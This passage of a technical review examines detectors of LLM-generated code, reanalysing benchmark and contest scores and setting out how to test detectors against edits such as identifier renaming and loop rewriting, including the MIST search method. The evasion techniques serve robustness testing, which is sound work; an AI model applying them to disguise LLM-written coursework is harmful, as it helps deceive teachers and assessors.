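Setting this equal to 0.1802 gives *p* = 0.1802/0.8198, or about 22%. This share is inferred, since the paper does not state it, but other published figures support it. With *p* at 22%, labelling everything human should score (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*), or 0.438, which matches the table. A coin toss should have an F1 of 0.305 on LLM code and 0.609 on human code, which average to the published 0.457. *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains* (Khamitov, 2026) also reports an LLM share of 22.3% in labelled test samples from a closely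 related contest.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on two of the paper's conclusions. Orel and colleagues suggest that naming habits carry over between languages, because a classifier using word frequencies did better than every neural encoder. But its score of 0.431 is just below the score for labelling everything human, so it may have flagged very little code as LLM-generated. They also conclude that detectors are good at recognising LLM code, because no LLM sample fooled every model while some human samples did. But if even one model flagged everything, no LLM sample could have fooled them all.

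The paper also gives the macro-F1, averaged over detectors, for each combination of familiar and new code:

| Test code | Mean macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, familiar language | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Familiar domain, new language | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| New domain, familiar language | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| New domain, new language | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Changing the domain caused most of the drop in macro-F1, and changing the language as well made no further difference. This agrees with the DroidDetect results, but the size of the domain's effect is uncertain because macro-F1 also depends on the share of samples that are LLM code. A detector that flags every sample as LLM-generated scores 0.33 when half the samples are LLM code and 0.20 when a quarter are. If general and research code have a lower share of LLM samples than algorithmic code does, that difference accounts for some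 of the fall from 0.63 to 0.20.

Orel and colleagues also examined which parts of a program most influenced the neural detectors. The detectors gave too much weight to contest templates such as `class Solution` and `#include`, while explanatory words and comment marks often led them to label human code as LLM-written. People rarely explain their contest solutions, so in the training data an explanation is good evidence of an LLM. The same cue produces false alarms in research code, where people explain a great deal.

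Orel and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, on a 5% sample of the benchmark without giving them any labelled examples. Gemini's macro-F1 was 0.572 when it answered directly and 0.623 when it reasoned first, while Gemma's fell from 0.585 to 0.549 with reasoning. Neither model is accurate enough to justify accusing anyone of using an LLM, but both did better than detectors trained on half a million samples.

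Identifying which model family had generated the code was harder still. The best detector, built on ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.328 over 12 classes. It correctly identified 99.6% of human samples and 80.7% of OpenAI samples, but misclassified 47.6% of samples from StarCoder, a family trained mostly on open-source code, as human. The average macro-F1 across all detectors was 0.149 on code from models that had appeared in training and 0.046 on code from new models in the same families.

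### How a misplaced threshold ruins a score

A detector with a macro-F1 below chance may still have learned to separate LLM code from human code. Suppose a test set contains 220 LLM samples and 780 human ones, and the detector scores every LLM sample higher than any human sample, so its AUC is 1.0. If human code from the new domain scores higher than the human code in training, 620 of the 780 human samples might lie above the old threshold. The macro-F1 at that threshold would be about 0.38.

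The detector then flags 620 human samples along with all 220 LLM samples. Its F1 is 0.42 on LLM code and 0.34 on human code, for a macro-F1 of 0.38, which is worse than tossing a coin. Raising the threshold would correct all of these errors without further training.

The smaller share of LLM code cannot by itself explain the low macro-F1 scores. A detector with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a macro-F1 of 0.95 on an even mix. If LLM code falls to 22% of the samples and nothing else changes, the detector's macro-F1 drops only to 0.93. For macro-F1 to fall to around 0.3, the detector's output scores must relate to authorship differently on the new code than they did in training.

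Length may be one reason. In *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Ispas and Nisioi (2026) measured program lengths in the contest data that includes Khamitov's samples. LLM programs in the training set averaged 1,053 characters and human ones 600, so a classifier could do quite well by treating length as a sign of an LLM. Programs in the test set averaged 1,421 characters, longer than either training average. Human programs were the longer ones in the C++ and Java training data, but those languages made up less than 9% of the training set.

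### SemEval-2026 Task 13

SemEval's Task 13 turned this kind of test into a public contest. Its contacts were Daniil Orel and Preslav Nakov, who also worked on AICD Bench. In the binary part, teams trained on 500,000 samples of algorithmic code, 91.5% of them in Python, and then submitted answers for 500,000 test samples in eight languages. The organisers kept the test labels secret, except for 1,000 labelled samples they released so teams could see roughly what to expect.

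The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.305. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, compare it with a "random baseline" of 0.50, but that figure is one divided by the number of classes. With 22% LLM code, random guessing actually scores about 0.46 and labelling everything human scores 0.44, both higher than the CodeBERT baseline.

Several teams did far better. The rankings below are the ones they reported. Skurla and colleagues call theirs unofficial because it comes from the default leaderboard of Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest.

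| System | Method | Place among 81 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ispas and Nisioi | Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 6th | 0.737 |
| Skurla and colleagues | Fine-tuned Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 10th | 0.698 |
| *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* | Small decision tree plus hand-written rules | Top 15% | 0.674 |
| Khamitov | Classifier that reads only comments | Not reported | 0.638 |
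| Organisers' baseline | Fine-tuned CodeBERT | None | 0.305 |

Chauhan and Nur (2026) report a higher test-set score, 0.845, in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, for a UniXcoder detector trained partly on code with its names hidden. But they don't give its place in the ranking, and the precision and recall they report for each class are consistent only if about half the samples were LLM code. They may have tested the detector on an easier mix than the official one, so the score can't safely be compared with the others.

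Two detectors in the table use the same encoder, CodeBERT, but the organisers' baseline scored 0.305 and Ispas and Nisioi's detector scored 0.737. Ispas and Nisioi trained theirs on equal numbers of samples from each language and class, so Python no longer dominated. During training, they randomly deleted some comments and file headers and replaced some numbers and strings with placeholders to keep the network from relying on them. They also split long programs into overlapping pieces and combined the scores, and they chose the threshold with unfamiliar code in mind. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

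Even this detector was less reliable on new languages. On a labelled part of the test set, it misclassified 14% of C++ and Java samples, 19% of C samples and 20% of JavaScript samples. A larger encoder, CodeT5+, misclassified 38% of the JavaScript samples.

Comments were useful even to a very simple classifier. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* describes a decision tree that scored 0.656 while making at most two checks on each sample. It uses only the proportion of lines that are comments and the proportion of comment words that are verbs. When the same team trained classifiers on the output of GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, macro-F1 fell from 0.982 on validation data to 0.251 on 1,000 test samples. Khamitov's best system also ignored the code itself. It passed the comments to a network trained on ordinary prose, on the theory that an LLM explains a Go program much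 as it explains a Python one.

Some of the useful cues were artifacts of how the dataset was made. The FMI_SU team noticed that about 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples had the name of a programming language, such as `python`, alone on a line. Chat models often write this line to mark the start of a code block, and whoever extracts the code is supposed to remove it. The team first submitted predictions that labelled every sample human. Flagging the samples with such a line as LLM-generated then raised macro-F1 by 0.05. Ispas and Nisioi treated similar marks as data leakage and deleted them. A student who copies code from a chat window would normally leave the line out, so the rule is less useful in a classroom than in the contest.

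### Choosing a threshold for unfamiliar code

Moving the threshold was often the easiest way to improve a detector's score. Skurla and colleagues' version of Gemma 3 scored only 0.480 with the usual threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 1.0, so that the detector flagged a sample only if it assigned it a probability of 1.0, increased the score to 0.698. The same change took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.545 to 0.638. Some samples still reached the 1.0 threshold, which shows how overconfident these networks are on unfamiliar code.

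Thenmozhi, Adithya and colleagues (2026), in *Bitzkrieg at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, raised their macro-F1 from 0.47 to 0.56 by recalibrating two CodeBERT models without further training. They used percentiles, which rank each sample's score against the others. A simple version would flag the highest-scoring 22% of samples. That works in a contest whose organisers have published labelled examples, but a teacher doesn't know what share of a class used an LLM, and if nobody did, the teacher would wrongly accuse 22% of the students.

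A threshold can also overfit the samples used to choose it. Khamitov raised the macro-F1 of a classifier based on syntax trees from 0.314 to 0.549 on the 1,000 labelled test samples by moving its threshold. On the official test set, the classifier scored 0.467, barely above guessing. The FMI_SU team chose separate thresholds for short, medium and long programs, which clearly improved results on the validation samples but did not reliably improve them on the test set.

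Ispas and Nisioi set their detector's threshold by simulating a shift to an unfamiliar language. They trained on two of the three languages, scored code in the third, and repeated this with each language held out in turn. They found the threshold with the highest macro-F1 across all these scores, then averaged it with a second threshold chosen on 1,000 training samples that a simpler classifier had got wrong. This is a sensible way to prepare for a new language, but it could not prepare the detector for a new domain because all the training code was algorithmic.

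Recalibration only helps if the scores still rank LLM code above human code. Subhiksha, Sanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned a CodeBERT model that had a recall of 0.879 and a precision of 0.221 on unfamiliar code. If about 22% of those samples were LLM code, the flagged samples had no higher a share of it than the whole set, which means the detector also flagged about 87% of the human code and a flag was no evidence that an LLM wrote the program. A higher threshold might have made this detector useful, but we can't tell from precision and recall at a single threshold.

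Setting a detector's threshold for a chosen false alarm rate requires only human-written samples, so someone can set it for their own kind of code with, say, 500 programs from before LLMs were available. Estimating how much LLM code the detector then misses requires LLM samples from the same setting, which are harder to get.

### Code with more than one author

So far every sample has had one author, but programmers often accept a suggestion, edit it and write the next part themselves. The third task in AICD Bench has separate classes for code of mixed authorship and for LLM code made to look human. ModernBERT was again the best detector, with a macro-F1 of 0.617. The table shows how it labelled three of the four classes.

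| True class | Labelled human | Labelled LLM-written | Labelled mixed | Labelled LLM code made to look human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| LLM-written | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Mixed | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |

The detector labelled 58.1% of mixed samples as entirely LLM-written, but it rarely labelled them as entirely human-written. It also labelled 23.3% of purely human-written samples as at least partly LLM-written, most often as mixed.

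Most of the errors on mixed code involved SwallowCode, the collection of 100,000 human-written programs that a Llama model had rewritten. None of the rewritten programs appeared in the training data. If the detector calls a completely rewritten program "LLM-written", that answer is wrong according to the dataset's label, but it may be a fair description of the text.

The contest had a similar four-class task, where the CodeBERT baseline scored 0.481. Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 with 0.686, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Thenmozhi and colleagues scored 0.49 with CodeBERT. On samples from DroidCollection, Skurla and colleagues' detector had its lowest F1 on mixed code, which it most often confused with ordinary LLM code.

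Mixed authorship and distribution shift are harder for detectors to handle together than separately. With a third class for mixed code, the DroidDetect copy trained on general code had a weighted F1 of 0.931 on that domain and 0.462 on algorithmic code. Copies trained on one language scored between 0.504 and 0.880 on the others with three classes, compared with 0.673 to 0.974 when they only had to tell human code from LLM code.

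The detectors may also be recognising something other than shared authorship. On AICD Bench, the strongest cues for mixed code included web addresses, file paths, small usage examples and documentation inside the program. Orel and colleagues take these as signs of two styles in one file, but many single-author programs contain them too, and a detector could use them to recognise the collections that supplied the mixed samples.

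### Looking for LLM-written lines

A detector that judged each line separately would not have to give a single label to a file written by both a human and an LLM. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) built a benchmark for line-level detection, starting with 4,814 Python files from CodeSearchNet, whose code predates LLM assistants.

The researchers then imitated a programmer working with an AI assistant. An LLM picked out self-contained pieces of a file and replaced each with a comment describing what the code should do, and an LLM then wrote new code to match. The researchers asked for between 10% and 100% of each file to be replaced, and repeated the process with three models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b. At least one model completed the process for 4,196 files. Where possible, the researchers also ran the project's own tests on each file before and after the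 changes and recorded whether it passed.

AIGCode Detector, another adaptation of DetectGPT, was the better of two existing detectors. Its highest F1 on single lines was 0.56. In a second test, the researchers joined neighbouring lines with the same author into chunks and had the detector label each chunk. The highest F1 in this test was 0.48, even though the chunk boundaries marked exactly where the author changed, which a user would not know.

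The detector's F1 of 0.56 may be no better than the score from flagging every line as LLM-generated. If a share *a* of the lines came from an LLM, flagging every line would score 2*a*/(1 + *a*), which reaches 0.56 when *a* is 39%. The models were asked to replace 55% of the lines on average, and at that share flagging every line would score 0.71. They sometimes replaced less than requested, so the real share, and the score from flagging every line, may have been lower.

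Single lines are hard to classify because they contain little evidence. Twenty weak clues can add up to strong evidence, but five independent tokens that each favour an LLM by 1.2 to 1 give combined odds of only 2.5 to 1. Many lines, such as `return result`, are also identical whether a person or an LLM writes them. When an LLM replaces a human line with an identical one, the benchmark's label changes but the text doesn't, so no detector could classify both versions correctly from that line alone. It would have to use the surrounding lines, which could also lead it to mistake a person's line in an LLM's function for the LLM's work.

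Labelling each token would make this problem worse, because the programming language's grammar determines many of them. Patterson and colleagues mention HACo-Det, a dataset that labels each word's author, but it contains prose, not code.

### What one label for a file can mean

Giving a program a single label requires a rule about how much LLM code is enough for that label. DroidCollection gives the same label to a program whose first 10% came from a person and to one whose first 85% did. Binary tests also differ in how they handle mixed code. The contest's binary task was meant to contain only code with a single kind of author, whereas Skurla and colleagues counted mixed samples as LLM code when they analysed their detector on DroidCollection.

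A detector's score of 0.6 is an estimate of how likely the label "LLM-generated" is, and it does not mean that an LLM wrote 60% of the file. A long program written entirely by one person can score 0.6 because its style is ambiguous, and a program with one obviously LLM-written function can get the same score.

Detectors that split long files into pieces use a rule to combine the results. In one experiment, Khamitov kept the largest value across all pieces for each number in the encoder's output, so strong evidence in one piece could decide the verdict. This comes close to testing whether an LLM wrote any part of the file. Ispas and Nisioi compromised by averaging the two highest scores, then averaging the result with a mean that excluded the highest and lowest scores.

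The rule for combining the scores of a file's pieces affects how often human-written files are wrongly flagged. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written pieces and the errors are independent. If one flagged piece is enough to flag a file, a human-written file with six pieces has a 26% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.95⁶). Errors within one person's file are probably not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but long files would still be at greater risk than short ones. Averaging the scores reduces this risk but can miss a single LLM-written function in a long human program.

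## Specifying an adversarial test

An adversarial test measures how easily someone can reverse a detector's correct verdicts by editing the code. The result depends heavily on what the tester allows the editor to do. A detector that stays correct after 20 random variable renamings may fail when an editor can see its score and try 500 names. Readers can't check a claim that a detector is "robust to renaming" unless its developers specify what the editor knows, how many attempts the editor gets, and what counts as a failure.

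Security researchers describe the assumed attacker in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that claims of robustness without a threat model are often impossible to falsify or trivially false. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI systems by the same three properties. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, points out that success rates from tests with different threat models are not comparable.

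Even the most accurate detector needs adversarial testing. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, tested vulnerability-detection models and found little correlation between their accuracy on unaltered code and their robustness to edits.

### What the editor knows

An editor who is trying to change a detector's verdict may have one of four levels of access:

- With the detector's internals, the editor can calculate which tokens affect the score most and change those first.
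- With scores, the editor can make a change, see whether the score moved the right way, and keep or undo it.
- With verdicts only, the editor learns nothing from a change until the verdict flips, so the search usually takes more attempts.
- With no access, the editor has to guess, or practise on another detector and hope that the same edits work.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls full access "white-box", no access "no-box", and the levels between them "gray-box" and "black-box". The two middle terms are ambiguous. Carlini and colleagues, for example, use "black-box" both for editors who see the detector's scores and for those who see only its verdicts, so a tester should state which the editor can see.

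Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrates attacks on seven defences, sets a lower minimum, under which the attacker knows the network's design and training method and can query it.

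Even if a university lets only staff run its detector, the vendor may also sell access to students, and the university might not find out. It makes sense to test the detector against attackers who can see its scores, to learn how badly it could perform, and against attackers with no access, to estimate how badly it performs now.

### How much the editor can do

The threat model also needs to limit the editor's queries to the detector, amount of editing, time and skill. Tests of image classifiers usually allow only small changes, so that the subject of the picture stays the same. Someone disguising a program can make large changes, as long as the program still works and looks normal enough not to make a teacher suspicious. A limit on the amount of editing therefore mainly keeps the test realistic.

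Time matters more when a person does the editing than when a computer does. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes that a defence is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. But a student who needs six hours to disguise a two-hour assignment has little reason to bother. Skill also matters more when the editing is done by hand. A student who can restructure a program could perhaps have written it, but an automatic tool removes the need for that skill.

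The tester should also say whether the edits are chosen at random or found by a search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a search aimed at the weakness might find it quickly.

### Which edits to allow

Most tests allow only behaviour-preserving edits. Let *P*(*i*) stand for everything an observer can see when program *P* runs on input *i*, such as its output, its exit status and the files it writes. An edit that turns *P* into *P′* preserves behaviour if

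*P′*(*i*) = *P*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*

where *I* is the set of inputs that the program is meant to handle. The tester has to decide what belongs in *I* and whether running time counts as behaviour.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all programs that the editor can reach from *P* with the permitted edits and budget. The detector is robust on *P* if it labels every program in *A*(*P*) correctly. One mislabeled program disproves robustness, but proving it by testing would require checking the whole set. A program with 10 variables and 40 candidate names for each has about 10¹⁶ possible renamings. Testers therefore search only part of the set, and a detector may pass one search even though a better search would find a program it mislabels.

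| Type of edit | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Change indentation or line breaks | In Python, indentation decides which lines belong to a loop |
| Comments | Delete, add or reword them | Some Python programs read their own docstrings |
| Identifiers | Rename `total` to `s` | Another variable may already be named `s` |
| Expressions | Replace `a += b` with `a = a + b` | The two differ for Python lists |
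| Control flow | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | The new loop may skip a step |
| Unused code | Add a branch that never runs | A new variable may clash with an old one |
| Whole-program rewriting | Use a different algorithm | Almost any behaviour may change |

Testers often borrow their edits from research on other code models, but a borrowed list could easily omit the edits that matter most to a detector of LLM code. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers and counts 121 kinds of edit. About 86% of the papers renamed identifiers, but fewer than one in ten changed comments. Comments were among the most useful cues in the SemEval contest.

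Whole-program rewriting can also change a sample's correct label. If an LLM rewrites a student's program, the behaviour may stay the same, but the student is no longer the only author. Edits in this kind of test must preserve authorship as well as behaviour. Mechanical edits such as renaming arguably do, but samples that an LLM has rewritten belong in a separate test of mixed-authorship code.

An LLM can still help to design mechanical edits. *Auto-SPT* (2025) describes a system in which LLMs devise and implement the editing rules. Clone detectors, which check whether two pieces of code do the same job, performed worse against these rules than against existing ones. So a detector that passes a test with a fixed, hand-written list of rules might still fail against newly devised ones.

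### Checking that the program still works

Published editing tools can change a program's behaviour even when they are described as preserving it. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) applied 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving edits from four papers to C and C++ functions. After reading up to 20 results for each edit, they found that 23 changed what the code did. An edit that breaks the program should not count as a successful attack, even if the result fools the detector.

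No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, so testers rely on partial checks. Consider this Java loop, which adds up the non-negative numbers in an array:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}
```

A careless tool might turn it into this:

```java
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
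    i++;
}
```

In the first version, `continue` goes on to the next number, but in the second it skips `i++`, so the program loops forever at the first negative number. The second version still parses and compiles, and it passes every unit test whose array contains no negative numbers.

Parsing checks only that the code follows the language's grammar, so it misses a variable that the tool renamed in one place but not in another. A Java compiler catches that mistake, but Python normally reports an undefined name only when it runs the line. Compilation also misses changes in meaning. In Python, replacing `a += b` with `a = a + b` creates a new list instead of changing the existing one, so any other variable that refers to the old list won't include the added items. Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) treat this replacement as safe by design in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification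 by Adversarial Training*.

Unit tests can catch such errors, but only on the inputs they contain. Testers can cover more inputs with differential execution, which means running the original and edited programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, did this for 557 Java contest programs, with six generated inputs each. They kept an input only if the original program finished normally and gave stable results, which left 383 programs they could compare. They found no differences in 1,821 comparisons. Another of their datasets consisted of Java methods without the surrounding code needed to run them, so they could check only that the edited methods parsed. Collections of single functions, such as HMCorp, have the same problem.

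### Metamorphic testing and combined edits

Comparing a detector's output before and after an edit is a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed for programs whose correct output is hard to know. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a sine function returns the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2. Similarly, a code detector should classify a program the same way after an edit that preserves its authorship.

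A tester can use renaming to test a detector on code whose author is unknown. If the verdict changes after renaming, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. The tester still needs some samples with known authors, because a detector that flags everything would also pass.

Xu, Deng and colleagues used this approach on 14 clone detectors. They wrote 51 kinds of edit, then compared the effect of a light set of 11 with that of the full set. On Java contest code, GPT-OSS-20B, an LLM prompted to compare programs, lost an average of 2.2 points of F1 (on a scale of 100) under the light set and 27.2 under the full set. A tester who tried only the light set would have thought it nearly immune to such edits. Toma, a simpler detector, lost most of its performance under the light set on another dataset.

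Detectors trained for the task had an original F1 above 90 in 25 combinations of detector and dataset, and in 21 of these, F1 fell by at least 10 points under the full set of edits. On one dataset, CodeBERT fell from 99.7 to 52.9, and a detector called xASTNN fell from 99.3 to 90.4.

Different kinds of edit caused different losses even when the number of edits was similar. Inserting unused calculations or branches that never run took about 118 edits per contest program and made the code about 4.4 times as long in both cases, but the median loss was 70 points for the calculations and 48 for the branches. Length probably contributed to the losses, because some detectors cut off long inputs. Among comparable contest programs, CodeBERT's classification flipped for 15.8% of those that the edits made longer than its estimated input limit and 8.8% of those that still fit.

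The study supports testing edits both separately and together, and reporting which ones were used. Its figures do not predict how much performance a detector of LLM code would lose, because clone detectors compare two programs and their correct answers depend on behaviour rather than authorship. Some of the edited code also contains bizarre conditions, such as `((i) - 0) < ((T) * 1)`, that a teacher would surely notice.

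### Which way the verdict changes

Edits can make LLM code look human-written or human code look LLM-written. Someone who submits LLM code wants the first result. The second can happen by accident, through ordinary formatting, renaming or commenting, or deliberately, when someone wants to discredit the detector or another contributor.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a detector is missing LLM samples or flagging human ones. After Yin and colleagues altered HMCorp's test samples with an automated search called MIST, CodeGPTSensor's accuracy was 0.325 on Java and 0.260 on Python. The published precision and recall imply that on Java the detector missed 93.5% of the LLM samples and flagged only about 4% of the human ones, while on Python it missed 31% of the LLM samples and flagged nearly all of the human ones.

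Many tests alter only the LLM samples and would never reveal the second problem. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, studied this in prose detectors. They compared two versions of AUC:

one-sided AUC = AUC(unedited human text, edited machine text)

two-sided AUC = AUC(edited human text, edited machine text)

One of their edits inserted invisible zero-width characters. A simple detector that scores how predictable a text is had an AUC of 0.752 before the edit. After it, the one-sided AUC was 0.996, which makes the detector look almost perfect, but the two-sided AUC was only 0.576. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unedited human texts, the detector flagged 98% of edited human texts.

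The detector was mostly reacting to the invisible characters. Shill and Nandi measured the shift in scores in units of the original gap between the human and machine averages. If those averages start at 0 and 1, the edit raised them to 2.3 and 2.4. On average, edited machine text therefore scored far above unedited human text but barely above edited human text. Across nine detectors and two collections of text, 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit showed a one-sided gain, and none showed a significant two-sided gain.

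Zero-width characters are a smaller worry for code. Python rejects them outside strings and comments, and removing them from the prose restored the detectors' original performance. But testers can make the same mistake with any edit. If they run a formatter on only the LLM samples, a detector can appear robust because it responds to the formatter's changes.

The one-sided comparison, which alters only the LLM code, is still right for edits that only cheats would make, because honest students' code stays as it was. For edits that honest people also make, the tester needs to alter both classes. In either case, the tester should report the false positive rate alongside the recall. When Orel and colleagues tested an existing detector, M4, on LLM code designed to evade detection, it had a recall of 0.73 but recognised only 40% of human code as human.

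### Measuring the results

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only samples that the detector classified correctly before the attack:

ASR = samples whose verdict the attack reverses / correctly classified samples that it attacks

Yin and colleagues report it alongside three measures of how much querying and editing the attack requires. Mean queries is the average number of times the attack queries the detector before its first success. The identifier change rate is the share of a program's identifiers that the attack replaced. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the edited version. In a program with four identifiers, renaming `i` to `index` in five places gives an edit distance of 20 but an identifier change rate of only 25%.

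The mean query count and the identifier change rate include only successful attacks, so a weak attack can appear to need few queries and identifier changes. For example, an attack that succeeds on the easiest 5% of programs after 10 queries each, and fails on the rest after 1,000 each, has a mean query count of 10. The tester should also report the number of queries used in failed attacks.

Accuracy on a set of adversarial samples is often different from one minus the ASR. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 LLM programs, and an attack hides 45 of those 90. The ASR is 0.50. The accuracy depends on which programs go into the set, assuming that the 10 programs the detector missed at first stay misclassified:

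| Programs in the adversarial set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 90 that the attack targeted | 45/90 = 0.50 |
| All 100 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| Only the 45 successful attacks | 0/45 = 0 |

Yin and colleagues' results show such a gap. MIST's success rates against CodeGPTSensor were 53.8% on Java and 60.2% on Python, which would suggest accuracies of 0.46 and 0.40, but the reported accuracies were 0.325 and 0.260. The published figures also imply that LLM code made up about 71% of the Java adversarial set and 37% of the Python one, although HMCorp pairs every human function with an LLM one. The accuracies and success rates therefore probably describe different samples.

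Averages can also hide changes in individual verdicts, which matter to the students being judged. In one of Xu, Deng and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B's F1 rose by 0.3 points after the edits, but 3.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

### A specification for a university detector

Suppose a university wants to use a detector on Java assignments in a first-year course. It should set the numbers below before it sees any results. The number of human-written programs matters because false alarms should be rare, and a low rate is hard to estimate from a small sample. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000 human-written programs, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, but if it flags 1 of 100, the true rate could be above 5%.

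| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | After the permitted edits, the detector still catches most of the LLM programs it caught before. After ordinary edits, it flags fewer than 2% of human programs. |
| Detector | One fixed version, with a threshold that flags 5 of 1,000 human programs set aside for this purpose. |
| Human samples | Another 1,000 programs from courses before November 2022, one per student. |
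| LLM samples | 500 solutions to the same assignments from several current models. |
| Editor's knowledge | Test A: none. Test B: the detector's score for every version. |
| Budget per program | Test A: one edited version. Test B: 200 queries and 10 minutes of computer time. |
| Permitted edits | Formatting, comments, identifiers, expressions and control flow, first separately and then combined. No unused code and no rewriting by an LLM. |
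| Equivalence checks | Parse and compile each edited program. Run the course's unit tests and 200 generated inputs, with a time limit to catch endless loops. Have a programmer read 20 results for each type of edit, and drop any type that changes behaviour. |
| Hiding LLM code | Run Tests A and B on every LLM program that the detector catches. |
| False alarms | Reformat, rename and comment every human program without consulting the detector. Then repeat Test B on the human programs, searching for edits that get them flagged. |
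| Results to report | Recall and false positive rate before and after editing; ASR in each direction; queries for successes and failures; identifier change rate; edit distance; number of programs that failed the equivalence checks. |
| Passing mark | Recall of at least 0.70 before editing. ASR for hiding LLM code of at most 5% in Test A and 20% in Test B. No more than 10 of the 1,000 human programs flagged after any ordinary edit. |
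| Not covered | Other courses and languages, mixed-authorship code, and models told or trained to write like students. |

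## Testing against renamed and restructured code

A single small edit can reverse a verdict that a detector gave with near certainty. Yin and colleagues print two examples, both Java functions that ChatGPT wrote and that CodeGPTSensor labelled LLM-generated with a score of 99.99%. The first function copies part of one array into another. The researchers turned its `for` loop into a `while` loop:

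```java
for (int i = 0; i < len; i++) { ... }          // before

int i = 0;                                     // after
while (i < len) { ...  i = i + 1; }
```

CodeGPTSensor then labelled the function as human-written, with a score of 99.90%. The edit preserves the function's behaviour because the loop contains no `continue` statement that could skip the increment.

The second function combines several bitmaps with XOR. Yin and colleagues renamed its inner loop counter from `j` to `n`, which changed five characters, and the verdict went from 99.99% LLM-generated to 99.95% human-written. They chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how often a single edit changes the verdict.

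### Why the scores are so confident and so fragile

The percentages can't be real probabilities. A score of 99.99% means odds of 9,999 to 1 that an LLM wrote the function, and the score after renaming means odds of 1,999 to 1 that a person did. If both were right, changing `j` to `n` would have shifted the odds by a factor of about 20 million (9,999 × 1,999), which is far more evidence than the name of a loop counter can provide.

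Training explains much of this. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the score for the correct class approaches 100%, so training keeps pushing scores towards the extremes even after the network classifies the samples correctly. CodeGPTSensor's contrastive loss also moves human and LLM samples apart. But the training data contained no edited copies of the same function, so neither loss penalised the network for giving two near-identical versions opposite scores. The score has to drop from nearly 100% to nearly 0% somewhere between the two classes, and renaming one variable can be enough to cause that drop.

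Many of the differences between the classes are also easy to remove by editing. In 200 pairs of functions that Xu, Ni and colleagues read, ChatGPT gave its variables meaningful names about 98% of the time, while people more often used informal abbreviations such as `o` for "object". A network can classify nearly every HMCorp sample correctly by relying on habits like these. Programmers usually call nested loop counters `i` and `j`, and an LLM that follows this convention would seldom choose `n`. If `n` hardly ever appeared as a counter in the ChatGPT code used for training, the network may have learned to treat it as strong evidence that a person wrote the function. This is a guess, since Yin and colleagues did not trace which tokens caused the reversal.

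CodeGPTSensor's accuracy also fell on code that nobody had edited. Xu, Ni and colleagues took 376 Java functions from three GitHub projects created after 2022 and had ChatGPT write its own version of each. The detector correctly labelled 81% of the human functions and 84% of ChatGPT's, compared with 97% on HMCorp's Java test set. This time the prompt included the function's signature, the line that gives its name and parameters, so ChatGPT didn't have to invent a name. That removed one of the clearest differences between human and ChatGPT code in HMCorp, which may account for part of the drop.

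Some detectors seem to depend less on names. *CodeVision* (2025) describes one that arranges token probabilities into a two-dimensional map and classifies the map with a network designed for images. Renaming identifiers or inserting print statements barely affected its accuracy on Python, while adding unused code lowered it moderately. Converting the code to another programming language lowered accuracy the most. These edits appear to have been fixed rather than chosen by watching the detector's score, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a search for edits that fool it.

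### How MIST searches for an edit

Yin and colleagues automated the search with a program called MIST, short for Multi-objective Identifier and Structure Transformation. MIST needs the detector's score for every version it tries, as well as examples of human and LLM code, which the researchers took from HMCorp's training set. This assumes a fairly strong attacker, since someone facing a commercial detector would not normally have its training data, though another collection of code might work nearly as well.

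MIST first estimates how much each identifier contributes to the correct verdict. It replaces every occurrence of one identifier with a placeholder for an unknown word and records how far the score falls:

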